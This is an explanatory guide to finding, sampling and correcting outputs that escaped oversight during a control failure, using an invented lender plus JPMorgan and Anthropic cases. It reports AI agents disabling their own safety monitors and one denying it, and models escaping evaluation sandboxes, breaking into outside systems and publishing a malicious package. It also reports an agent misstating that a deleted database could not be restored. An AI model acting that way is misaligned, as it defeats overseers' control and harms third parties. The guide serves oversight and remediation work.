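# What to do about AI outputs that escaped oversight during a control failure

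## What does it mean for AI outputs to escape oversight?

An AI output escapes oversight when it takes effect without passing a check that the organisation running the system meant to apply. For example, a lender may require an employee to read every refusal letter its software writes, but for some weeks nobody does. Or the monitor a company uses to check its coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own) may stop working. By the time anyone notices, the letters have arrived and the code is running. Repairing the check restores oversight of later outputs but does nothing about those already released.

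Auditors, bank regulators and public agencies were dealing with failed checks on accounts, trades and benefit decisions long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. AI adds volume and speed, and AI agents can sometimes interfere with the checks they are subject to.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide loan applications and write to the applicants. Approvals go out automatically, but a member of staff must read each refusal before it is sent and can hold it back. On 3 March the lender installs a software update, and from then on refusals go out without waiting for this review. On 26 March the lender notices, restores the review step and confirms that it works. In the meantime the system has made 40,000 decisions, 12,000 of them refusals.

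Each of those decisions is an *output*, meaning anything an AI system produces that can have an effect, such as text, code or an agent's action. The reading step is a *control*, a specific check meant to prevent or catch bad outputs. Filters and automatic monitors are controls too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the word more broadly, for the policies and procedures that managers set up to meet their objectives. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) states that even a well-designed and well-run set of controls offers "reasonable, not absolute, assurance".

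*Oversight* is the wider arrangement by which people with authority supervise a system and can change what it does. At the lender, it includes the reading step, the manager who watches the monthly refusal rate, and the executive who could withdraw the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. It adds that people need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough influence to do so. Scholars disagree about how broadly to use the word, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) applies it mainly to governance and to review after the fact.

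A *control failure* is a period in which a control did not work as intended, whether or not any output was wrong. The *lapse window* runs from the control's first failure to its verified repair, which for the lender was 3 to 26 March. The *affected set* is every output that the control should have checked but did not. In the lender's case, these are the 12,000 refusals. The other 28,000 decisions also went out unread, but they are outside the set because nobody had planned to read them.

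Those approvals may still contain mistakes, such as loans that borrowers cannot repay. If so, the fault lies in how the lender designed its checks. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing the financial controls of US listed companies, distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it ran exactly as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a sound control does not run as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to perform it properly. Under the standard, a control can count as effective without working every time. If one reader had skipped one letter, the lender would need to look up that letter but would hardly need to investigate it as a lapse in the control.

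### Preventive and detective controls

Reading a letter before it is sent is a *preventive control*, because it acts before the output takes effect. A *detective control* is a planned, scheduled check that finds errors after they occur. The lender would have one if its auditors re-examined a few hundred past refusals every month. According to GAO, the main difference is timing. The value of a detective control also depends on how quickly the errors it finds are corrected. A monthly audit on 1 April would have come too late to shorten the lender's lapse, but a weekly audit could have found letters that no reader had signed off by about 10 March.

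GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-efficient, and to add detective controls where a risk needs both. If managers cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO tells them to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. This advice also applies when a preventive control fails, since a detective control may be the only one still working.

A *lookback review* is an organised examination of past outputs or decisions to find errors and the people they harmed. It also comes after the event, but an organisation starts one in response to some other failure rather than on a schedule.

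### A failed control is not the same as a wrong output

On 26 March, the lender knows that its control failed but not yet whether any of the refusals were wrong. Most of the 12,000 letters may be ones a careful reader would have passed, and some of the letters that staff did read before 3 March were probably mistaken. A control can work or fail whether or not the output is sound, so there are four possible combinations.

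| | The refusal is right | The refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff read the letter** | The process worked. | The reader missed the error. The letter lies outside the affected set, and a review confined to that set will not find it. |
| **Nobody read the letter** | The decision needs no correction, but the lender cannot know this until someone looks. | The applicant has lost a loan, and nobody had the chance to stop it. |

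Auditors treat whether a control works and whether an error has occurred as separate questions. To judge how severe a deficiency is under the PCAOB standard, they ask whether the controls have a reasonable chance of missing a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not whether one has actually occurred. Auditors also have to test a control directly, because they cannot infer that it works from an absence of errors. A lender that has received no complaints about its March refusals therefore has no evidence that the reading step was operating. It has only weak evidence that the refusals were right, because applicants seldom know why a lender turned them down.

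Some law follows the same logic. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires the firms it registers to supervise their business diligently. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) treated a breach of that duty as a violation that requires no underlying misconduct.

The opposite case in the table, in which a person checks an output and it is wrong anyway, has many documented examples. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human overseers failed to notice inaccurate outputs, failed to intervene effectively, or introduced their own errors and biases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a machine's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. The same work cites research in which dermatologists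 became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

This matters for measuring the damage. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong refusals that a reader would have caught, the affected set holds 12,000 × *e* wrong letters, but the lapse accounts for only 12,000 × *e* × *c* of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of refusals are wrong and readers catch half of those. The set then contains 240 wrong refusals, of which readers would have stopped 120 and missed the other 120. A thorough review will find both groups, and applicants in both have the same complaint. If the system was making the same mistakes in February, before the lapse, readers were approving some wrong refusals then too.

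### How controls lapse

In the most obvious case, an engineer, a software update or the AI system itself switches off a control. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which agents doing routine coding work weakened the safety monitoring around them, and one of them then denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. The lender's lapse belongs here too, although nobody there decided to stop the reading. A switch-off often leaves a dated trace, such as a changed setting or an update's installation record, which helps establish when the lapse window began.

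A control can also run normally without receiving the data it is meant to check, as happened at J.P. Morgan Securities when missing data feeds left its trade surveillance without a large part of the orders. This is harder to notice because the program is on and reports no fault, and the absence of alarms looks much the same as when it has checked the data and found no problems.

Outputs also escape oversight when a person signs off on them without reading them, a practice that became notorious as "robo-signing" in US foreclosures. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems that include people only "to check a box" and leave no real room for their judgement. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Such sign-offs make the records misleading. If the lender's staff had spent March clicking "approved"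 on roughly 520 refusals a day without opening them, every letter would carry a sign-off and the records would show perfect compliance.

How hard an organisation has to look therefore depends on the kind of lapse. The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching the work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is never sufficient alone. If staff signed letters without reading them, a second person would perform the control again by reviewing letters the staff had passed and checking whether the same ones pass. The ranking also helps specify what "verified" means in the definition of the lapse window. An engineer's assurance on 26 March that the reading step is back would not be enough to close the window. Seeing a reader stop a test letter with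 an obvious error would be a much better reason to close it.

### The work that follows

The lender first has to stop sending unread refusals, because each further day adds about 520 to the affected set. It can do this without shutting the system down, by holding refusals in a queue until staff can read them. It then has to preserve the records, find the affected set, review it, correct the wrong decisions, notify the people and authorities who should know, and compensate those who lost something. *Redress* is what the lender does for a harmed applicant, and it can be a new decision, a refund, compensation or a corrected record. The tasks come in this order because the lender cannot review letters it has not found, or correct a decision before learning that it was wrong. The later tasks overlap, since a corrected decision is of little use to an applicant who never hears of it.

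Preserving records comes before all investigative work because the evidence of how a wrong output came about may disappear with time. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify what investigators need in order to explain an agent's failure: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. In their example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a usage limit blocks the lookup. The advice may read well, so investigators can tell what went wrong only from the record of the failed lookup. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that a six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that built up gradually, and that manipulated material in an agent's working context may not outlast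 the incident.

Correction depends on records too. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that some actions can't be undone (nobody can unread an email) and that others can be reversed only if logs, earlier versions of the data or backups already exist. In one case he describes, an AI coding agent deleted a user's production database and said a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one and recovered the data. An agent's own account of the damage is therefore a poor guide to what an organisation can still recover.

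The lender's saved copy should include the 12,000 letters as sent, the application data the system had at the time, the software versions from before and after 3 March, and the logs of sending and reading. It should also include February's reading logs, which show what the control looked like when it worked. The lender should make the copy before anyone repairs the fault, if it can do so without letting more letters out. The quickest repair is often to reinstall the old version over the new one, which can erase the best evidence of what the update changed.

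## Which outputs were affected?

On 26 March the lender's rough answer is every refusal sent after the update. It needs an exact list before anyone can review those refusals. To make one, it has to find out when the failure began, get a record that contains every refusal from that period, trace the refusals into other systems, and check whether the same fault has disabled other controls. It should then test the search on cases it already knows about, and write down what it has left out and why.

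Errors at this stage are harder to correct than errors in the review itself, because a letter left off the list is never reviewed. If a reviewer misjudges a letter, a complaint from the applicant or a check by a colleague may give the reviewer a chance to correct the mistake.

### Dating the failure

A control can fail long before anyone notices. If the lender started the lapse window at the discovery, it would look only at letters from 26 March onwards and miss nearly all of the 12,000. The update of 3 March is a much better starting point, but the lender has yet to confirm that the lapse began then. One branch may have tried the new version in February, or the old version may have released any refusal that had waited more than five days, which would have made no difference until the readers fell behind.

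The lender can test the date by working backwards from 3 March, comparing the refusals it sent each day with those a reader had opened, and stopping at a run of days on which the two match. Someone should also re-read a few letters from those days, in case staff signed them off unread. Each additional week adds about 3,600 refusals to the review, which gives the managers who will pay for it a reason to choose a late date, so someone else should approve the date.

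The end of the window needs similar care, because affected letters can go out after the repair. The lender confirmed on 26 March that the reading step worked again, but letters that had already skipped it might still have been waiting at the printer. If they went into the post on 27 March, they belong in the affected set.

### Listing the outputs

The lender can't find the unread refusals in the reading step's log, because they bypassed that step. The lender needs a list of refusals from a source that did not depend on the failed control, and it has a few such sources.

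| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading log | Refusals that staff opened | Every refusal that bypassed the reading step |
| Loan system's decision log | Refusals that the system issued | Decisions lost in a crash or restart |
| Mailing company's dispatch record | Letters and emails that left the building | Refusals that appeared only on the website |
| Complaints | Applicants who objected | Applicants who had no idea that anything was wrong |

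The affected outputs are the refusals sent during the window that no record shows a reader opened before dispatch. The lender can find them by taking a list of every refusal sent in the window and removing those that the reading log shows were opened in time. That list has to come from a source other than the reading log. The log includes only refusals that a reader opened, so if the lender uses it for both, the number affected will always be zero.

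Comparing two independent sources gives some idea of how many outputs both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way, using a method called capture–recapture. Suppose 11,700 of the lender's refusals appear in both the decision log and the dispatch record, 200 appear only in the decision log, and 100 appear only in the dispatch record, for a total of 12,000. The lender multiplies 200 by 100 and divides by 11,700. The result is about 1.7, so perhaps one or two more refusals are in neither source.

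This estimate assumes that a refusal missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. If both records leave out everyone who applied through the mobile app, thousands of refusals could be missing and the estimate would still be 1.7. It is therefore worth checking where each record gets its data before relying on their agreement.

### Following copies and later uses

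The refusal is in the lender's customer file as well as the applicant's letter. A loan broker may also have a copy, and the refusal may have gone into the monthly statistics or the data for training the next version of the software.

Some of these copies lead to further decisions. Suppose the system wrongly refuses an applicant on 10 March, and the applicant tries again in May. The system gives a lower score because the file shows a recent refusal. A member of staff reads the May letter, sees that it agrees with the file, and approves it. The May refusal is outside the affected set because somebody checked it, but it would not have happened without the March error. The lender should keep a list, linked to the affected set, of later decisions that relied on a March refusal. If it corrects only the March letter, the applicant may keep losing loans because of the March error.

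### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

An engineer who examines the update may find that the lender's problem extends beyond refusal letters. If the update switched off every setting that makes the software wait for staff approval, letters cutting customers' credit limits may also have gone out unread, and so may letters from the mortgage department or from a subsidiary that installed the update a week later. Each of these groups of letters would have its own lapse window and affected set.

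How far the lender looks depends on how it describes the cause. If the description is "the refusal queue failed", it will check only that queue, but if it is "an update can change approval settings without anyone noticing", it will check every update since it bought the software. The broader description is more useful but could require an enormous search. A reasonable compromise is to compare one week's outputs with that week's approvals for each system, and to build a full list of affected outputs only where the two don't match. Testing whether each approval step works today is quicker, but it could miss a step that was off until a later update switched it back on.

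### Testing the search and recording exclusions

Before relying on the list, the lender should check whether it contains the refusals that the lender already knows went out unread. It may know of some from complaints, from employees who applied for loans, or from the day it discovered the fault. The people running the search should not know which cases these are. If the list contains 97 out of 100, the three missing cases deserve more attention than the percentage. For example, all three might be joint applications, which the system stores under the second applicant's name. The list is then probably missing all the other joint applications too.

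The lender also has to account for what it leaves out. The 28,000 approvals are the largest exclusion. The dispatch record might also contain 12,150 refusal notices because 150 applicants received both a letter and an email, and removing the duplicates brings the number back to 12,000. For each exclusion, the lender should record the rule, the reason, the number of items and the person who approved it. Somebody should then check a few of the excluded items, because a category such as "test accounts" may include real customers.

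### Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had to search its own tests in this way. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The main control was that the test network was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the exercises, left the network connected. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false.

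On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It scanned 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

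Stopping the evaluations on the first day kept the affected set from growing during the search. Sending notices within four days also made sense, even though the search later proved incomplete, because it let the affected organisations start securing their systems. Legal deadlines can also leave little choice about timing. A quick search causes problems when people treat its first result as the final count.

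One of the incidents also shows how far the effects of a single output can spread. A model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One of the systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. A list of what the model published would include the package but not the 15 systems or the database.

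In August, while assembling transcripts (the full records of what its models had written and done) for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident in January 2026. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incident to April. The January intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

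Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, in a publication that also revised its explanation of the models' behavior. It said the July search had missed transcripts because it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant material, given the number of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. Such an agentic search can be fast, but it does not by itself produce a complete inventory that someone could check the results against. The missed transcripts came from runs that turned out to have internet access, so the search had failed to find all the runs that needed review, however well it judged the ones it found.

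Another weakness was that Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs based on where it believed Claude could have had internet access. The incidents had happened because the company was wrong about which environments had a connection. Its existing monitoring could not make up for this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest omission from this monitoring was evaluations by outside companies. For many of the runs, the July search was probably the first check.

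After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, from environments for training models, and from agents working under other agents. Anthropic first scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, just under 2 per cent of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

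This design was much better because it looked for traces of a connection and did not rely on anyone's belief about where connections existed. Finding the four known incidents was a useful but small test. If a search had an independent 50% chance of finding each incident, it would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also similar, since all came from exercises built by Irregular. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, so if a model had reached the internet without leaving a recognisable address in its transcript, Claude would never have reviewed the case. Any search of transcripts also requires that the transcripts exist, and in a separate gap on a contractor platform, Anthropic's logging failed too.

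The phrase "similar or worse severity" also excludes less severe cases, which is easy to overlook. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic considered these actions significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and found that they had minimal effects. That may be right, but anyone who took the September result to mean that nothing else had happened would have been mistaken.

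On 2 September, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, US Representative Greg Casar sent the company a letter objecting that it had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether the company could now affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

If its search worked, a company can say that the material it searched contained only three incidents, but an outsider learns little from this without a description of the material. Anthropic's later account was more informative on this point because the company named the kinds of transcript it had scanned and explained how it chose which ones to review more closely.

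Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs could provide an independent check on a search of transcripts. They record connections whether or not they appear in the model's output, and they would still exist if someone misfiled a transcript.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

JPMorgan had a similar problem on a larger scale. Banks use trade surveillance software to search orders for signs of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. In June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that some of its surveillance was not receiving all the data. It then reviewed its systems worldwide and found gaps on at least 30 trading venues, some of which went back to 2014 or earlier. The CFTC found that on one US market the bank had failed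 to monitor billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99 per cent of the total.

The bank had not configured certain data feeds to deliver complete records. A quarterly comparison of the data it should have received with the data in its surveillance systems might have revealed this. But the bank left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed they were a "golden source" and needed no testing. Even if an exchange's own order records are perfect, some may not reach the bank. This was in effect an undocumented exclusion, since the comparison could show no gaps every quarter while nobody tested the most important feeds.

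Counting the venues under surveillance would not have exposed the problem either, because an exchange can be included even if most of its orders never reach the software. When JPMorgan settled an earlier spoofing case with the CFTC in September 2020, it stated that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time. To find them, it needed to compare the orders placed on each exchange with the orders the software received. The lender would make the same mistake if it counted the branches that had a reading step instead of the letters staff had read.

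JPMorgan's case also shows why one search has to lead to others. The bank found the first gaps when it connected one exchange, and learned their full extent only through the worldwide review. If it had repaired only the feeds it noticed in June 2021, the others could have remained incomplete. It told the CFTC about the problem that year, and says it had fully repaired the gaps by 2023.

Three regulators penalised JPMorgan in 2024, for a total of about $448 million. In March, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, fined it $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. In May, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited the bank with $100 million of what it had paid the other two. The CFTC and the Federal Reserve dated the problem from 2014 to 2023, while the OCC's *Consent Order* found deficiencies in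 the surveillance programme since at least 2019. An organisation that relies on a regulator's finding to date a lapse may therefore leave several years of affected outputs out of its search.

In February 2024, before any of these penalties, JPMorgan said in a filing quoted by Banking Dive that its own review of the missing data was nearly complete and had not identified any employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. This is evidence that the consequences were limited, but it comes from the organisation that had failed to monitor the trades. On the US market with the largest known gap, most of the missing orders came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. A finding about employees does not cover misconduct by those firms, unless the bank would have counted it as harm to the market.

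The later orders required independent reviews mainly of JPMorgan's surveillance, and left the review of past trading to the bank. The OCC told the bank to conduct this lookback, which had to identify the surveillance gaps and any misconduct that the bank had previously missed. The OCC could widen the lookback or extend it further back, and the bank's internal auditors had to validate the work. An independent third party had to assess the surveillance programme, including its list of venues and its data comparisons. The CFTC likewise told JPMorgan to complete its own review of past trading and to hire a consultant to examine its surveillance policies and controls, as well as its measures for dealing with the trading that it had failed to monitor. Barnes (2024), in *JP Morgan restricted from onboarding new venues and fined US$350 million*, reports the same division of work in the Federal Reserve's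 order.

Independent experts had to examine whether the bank could monitor trades properly in future, but none of the three regulatory orders required them to repeat the search for past misconduct. The regulators received the bank's reports and could ask for more, which is a real safeguard but a weaker one than having an outsider select some of the missing trading orders and check whether the bank's conclusion holds.

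The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 and announced this on 16 April. It said the bank's safety and legal compliance no longer required the order, but Banking Dive notes that it gave no details of its reasoning. There was no indication at the time that the Federal Reserve had ended its own order. The OCC's decision suggests that it was satisfied with the bank's current surveillance, but doesn't show what happened in the billions of orders that the software never received.

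### When the records are incomplete

JPMorgan could go back to order data that still existed, but an organisation that has lost its records needs a rule for deciding whom to include. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) provides one in Regulatory Guide 277, *Consumer remediation* (2022), which applies to firms with Australian financial services or credit licences whose failures have caused losses to consumers. ASIC tells these firms to begin the review period on the date when they reasonably suspect the failure first caused a consumer loss. Where records are missing, firms may use assumptions, but these should err in the consumer's favour, and the firm should be able to explain and document them.

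The ASIC start date depends on loss, whereas the lapse window begins when the control fails. The two dates may coincide, but on 26 March the lender does not know which refusals were wrong. If it started from a proven loss, it could leave out earlier letters because nobody had reviewed them yet. The standard of reasonable suspicion helps because the lender can suspect losses from 3 March onwards without having proved any.

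But suppose the lender's reading logs for 20 February to 2 March no longer exist. It sent about 5,700 refusals in those 11 days. The installation record shows that the update arrived on 3 March, and the logs from before 20 February match the letters sent. The lender therefore has little reason to suspect an earlier failure, and it probably does not have to include all 5,700 letters just because the logs are missing.

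Suppose an applicant produces a refusal dated 26 February that contains somebody else's name and income, an error that a reader would almost certainly have caught. The lender then learns that two branches had been testing the update since 20 February. It now has good reason to suspect that the failure started earlier, but it has no logs of which letters staff read. To favour the customers, the lender could assume that nobody read the refusals from those branches, and add them all to the affected set except where other evidence shows that somebody did. This may include some letters that staff did read, which would take extra time to review. The opposite assumption would save that time but could miss unread refusals that lost applicants a loan.

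The rule is harder to apply when the application data has disappeared as well. The lender can treat an applicant's letter as unread, but it cannot easily decide whether the refusal was right. Assuming that every such applicant should have received the loan would not help those who could not repay it. It would be more helpful to offer a fresh decision based on current information, without counting the March refusal against the applicant. The new decision would not show what the right decision was in March, and the lender should say so in its records. An assumption that puts somebody on the list for review can be very broad, because the main burden is the review itself, but an assumption that determines the result has to fit the kind of harm the person may have suffered.

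"Proof drills", proposed in 2026, are meant to expose such gaps before a control fails. In a drill, an organisation tests whether it can reconstruct a case. The lender could choose a refusal from last autumn and ask employees who had no part in it to find the letter, the data behind it, the software version, and the name of the reader. If they can't find the software version for one letter in an ordinary week, they are unlikely to find it for 12,000 letters in a crisis.

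If the lender picks a case from its own decision log, the drill cannot reveal refusals missing from the log. The lender could instead start with a letter from the mailing company's files, or with a refusal that an employee received after applying through the website, and try to trace it back. In a larger drill, the lender could pretend that the reading step had failed on one Tuesday in October, and time how long its staff take to list every refusal sent that day and every later decision that relied on one.

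## How many of the affected outputs must be reviewed?

The lender now has a list of 12,000 refusals that went out without review. How many it has to read depends on what it wants to find out. A random sample of a few hundred letters can show roughly how common wrong refusals are, but not which letters outside the sample are wrong. If the sample suggests that 4 per cent of the refusals were wrong, the lender can report about 480 errors to its board and set money aside for them, but it still will not know who most of the affected applicants are.

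A sensible default is to give each output the check it missed. Reading all 12,000 refusals would take roughly as much work as the lender had planned to spend on them in March. The lender can hardly argue that this work is now disproportionate, although staff will have to do it on top of the current letters. If the failed control was automatic, the organisation can often run it on the saved outputs. If the control only checked one output in twenty, a late sample of the same size makes up for most of what the organisation missed.

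Drawing a sample first is still worthwhile, because it takes only days and can make the full review much quicker. If every wrong refusal in the sample concerns an applicant with two employers, the lender can search its records for all such applicants and read their letters before the others.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read 300 random refusals and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the refusals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the lender can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of its refusals are wrong. More generally, if a sample of any reasonable size *n* contains no errors, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

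Finding no errors in a sample of 300 of the 12,000 letters is good evidence against widespread errors, but 1% of the letters could still be wrong, which would mean 120 people were wrongly refused.

Lowering that limit soon requires reviewers to read many more letters. To be 95 per cent confident that the set contains fewer than ten wrong refusals, they would have to read about 3,100 letters and find no errors. To be equally confident that it contains none, they would have to read 11,400, or 95 per cent of the set, and again find no errors, because a single wrong refusal could be anywhere in it. A lender that needs that much assurance may as well have all 12,000 letters read.

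The calculation assumes that every letter had the same chance of selection, which would not be true of the first 300 letters of 3 March or of 300 letters from applicants who complained. It also assumes that the lender fixed the sample size in advance and reports whatever it finds. If 1 per cent of the refusals are wrong, a batch of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no wrong refusals. A lender that draws five batches and reports only the best one has a 22 per cent chance of being able to report a batch with no wrong refusals.

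### How large a sample to draw

Most samples will contain some errors, and the lender then wants to know how precisely it can estimate the error rate. The usual formula for the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the error rate that the lender expects and *d* is the margin of error it will accept, both as fractions. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin quadruples the sample.

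Choosing *p* is awkward because the lender has to guess the error rate to plan the study that will measure it. The effect of this guess on the sample size depends on how the lender defines precision.

| Expected error rate | Letters needed for a margin of 1 percentage point | Letters needed for a margin of one fifth of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 192 | 19,112 |
| 2% | 753 | 4,706 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 1,825 |
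| 10% | 3,458 | 865 |
| 50% | 9,604 | 97 |

Rare errors need much larger samples than common ones if the lender wants its count of wrong refusals to be within a fifth of the true number. With a fixed margin of one percentage point, the formula gives smaller samples for rarer errors, but that margin is nearly useless when the expected error rate is half a percent. Reviewers would find about one wrong letter among the 192, and the formula becomes unreliable with so few errors.

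The table assumes an unlimited supply of letters, so one entry exceeds the 12,000 in the set. To correct for a set of *N* outputs, the lender can divide each entry *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*. This reduces 753 to 709 and 19,112 to about 7,370, which is still more than half the set.

If nobody has a good guess at the error rate, assuming 50 per cent is the cautious choice for a fixed margin of error because it gives the largest sample. It takes less work to read a pilot of 100 or 200 letters, use its error rate as *p*, and then extend the sample. The lender guesses 2 per cent and draws 760 letters.

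### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The reviewers flag 38 of the 760 letters as wrong, which is 5 per cent. That is not yet the error rate, because reviewers make mistakes too. Their *sensitivity* is the share of wrong refusals that they flag, and their *specificity* is the share of sound refusals that they pass. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.98. The letters they flag are then a mixture of wrong refusals they caught and sound ones they misjudged:

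apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for surveys with imperfect medical tests. For the lender, it gives (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03/0.78, or about 3.85 per cent. That is roughly 462 wrong refusals among the 12,000, compared with 600 without the correction.

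The corrected number is lower because sound letters far outnumber wrong ones. If the reviewers went on to read all 12,000 letters, they would flag about 370 of the 462 wrong refusals and about 230 of the 11,538 sound letters, so nearly two in five flagged letters would need no correction. Reading every letter is the best way to find harmed applicants, but the reviewers would still miss about 92 wrong refusals, and those applicants would hear nothing.

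A second reviewer could go through the 11,400 letters that the first one passed. If the two made their mistakes independently, the second would catch about 74 of the 92 faulty letters and miss 18, but would also flag another 226 or so sound letters. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because careful reviewers often miss the same faulty letters.

At low error rates, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the lender had assumed a specificity of 0.95, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 38 flags. At 0.96 it would be about 158 wrong refusals, and at 0.99 about 608. Sensitivity matters much less: raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the estimate from 462 to 409. A lender that wants a low estimate therefore has a motive to underestimate its reviewers' specificity.

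Measuring both figures is better than assuming them. The lender can mix letters with known answers into the reviewers' pile without telling them which ones they are. Fifty letters with errors would give a rough estimate of sensitivity. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 67 to 89 per cent. The errors should resemble those the system makes, because easy ones, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person, would inflate the estimate.

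Reviewers' mistakes also make the estimate less precise. With 760 letters, the margin around the apparent 5 per cent is about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.78 widens it to about 2 points, so the 12,000 letters could contain from about 220 to 700 wrong refusals, even if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right. The rule of three needs a similar adjustment. If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of errors and flag none of 300 letters, there could still be up to about 150 wrong refusals, rather than 120.

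### Reviewing the high-stakes cases in full

The lender can also divide the set into groups, or *strata*, and review them at different rates. A common design is to read every case in which an error would do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. The consultants in the US foreclosure review of 2011 to 2014 combined full reviews and samples in much this way.

Suppose 2,000 of the refusals went to people who had asked for a loan to pay overdue rent or a debt already in collection. Reviewers read all of these and find 162 wrong refusals. They also read a random sample of 1,000 letters from the remaining 10,000 and find 30. Leaving reviewer error aside, each letter in that sample represents ten, so the lender estimates 300 wrong refusals in the larger group and 462 in total. If it pooled the results instead, it would count 192 errors in 3,000 letters, or 6.4 per cent, and conclude that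 768 refusals were wrong. That estimate is too high because the high-stakes letters are overrepresented among those read and were wrong more often.

Strata also help reviewers find errors concentrated in one group. Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 60 of the 12,000 applicants who have hyphenated surnames. They account for half a per cent of the letters, and a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The overall error rate might look acceptable even though the system refused everyone in one group. If the lender suspects a group like this, it should read all 60 letters, which takes a morning.

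The weakness of this design is that somebody has to decide where the risk lies before the review has found anything. For example, Anthropic routinely monitors how its own staff use its models. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company checks 25 per cent of certain coding agents' potentially serious actions, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02 per cent of everything else. These rates are a reasonable way to allocate limited effort, but according to the same commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to revise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

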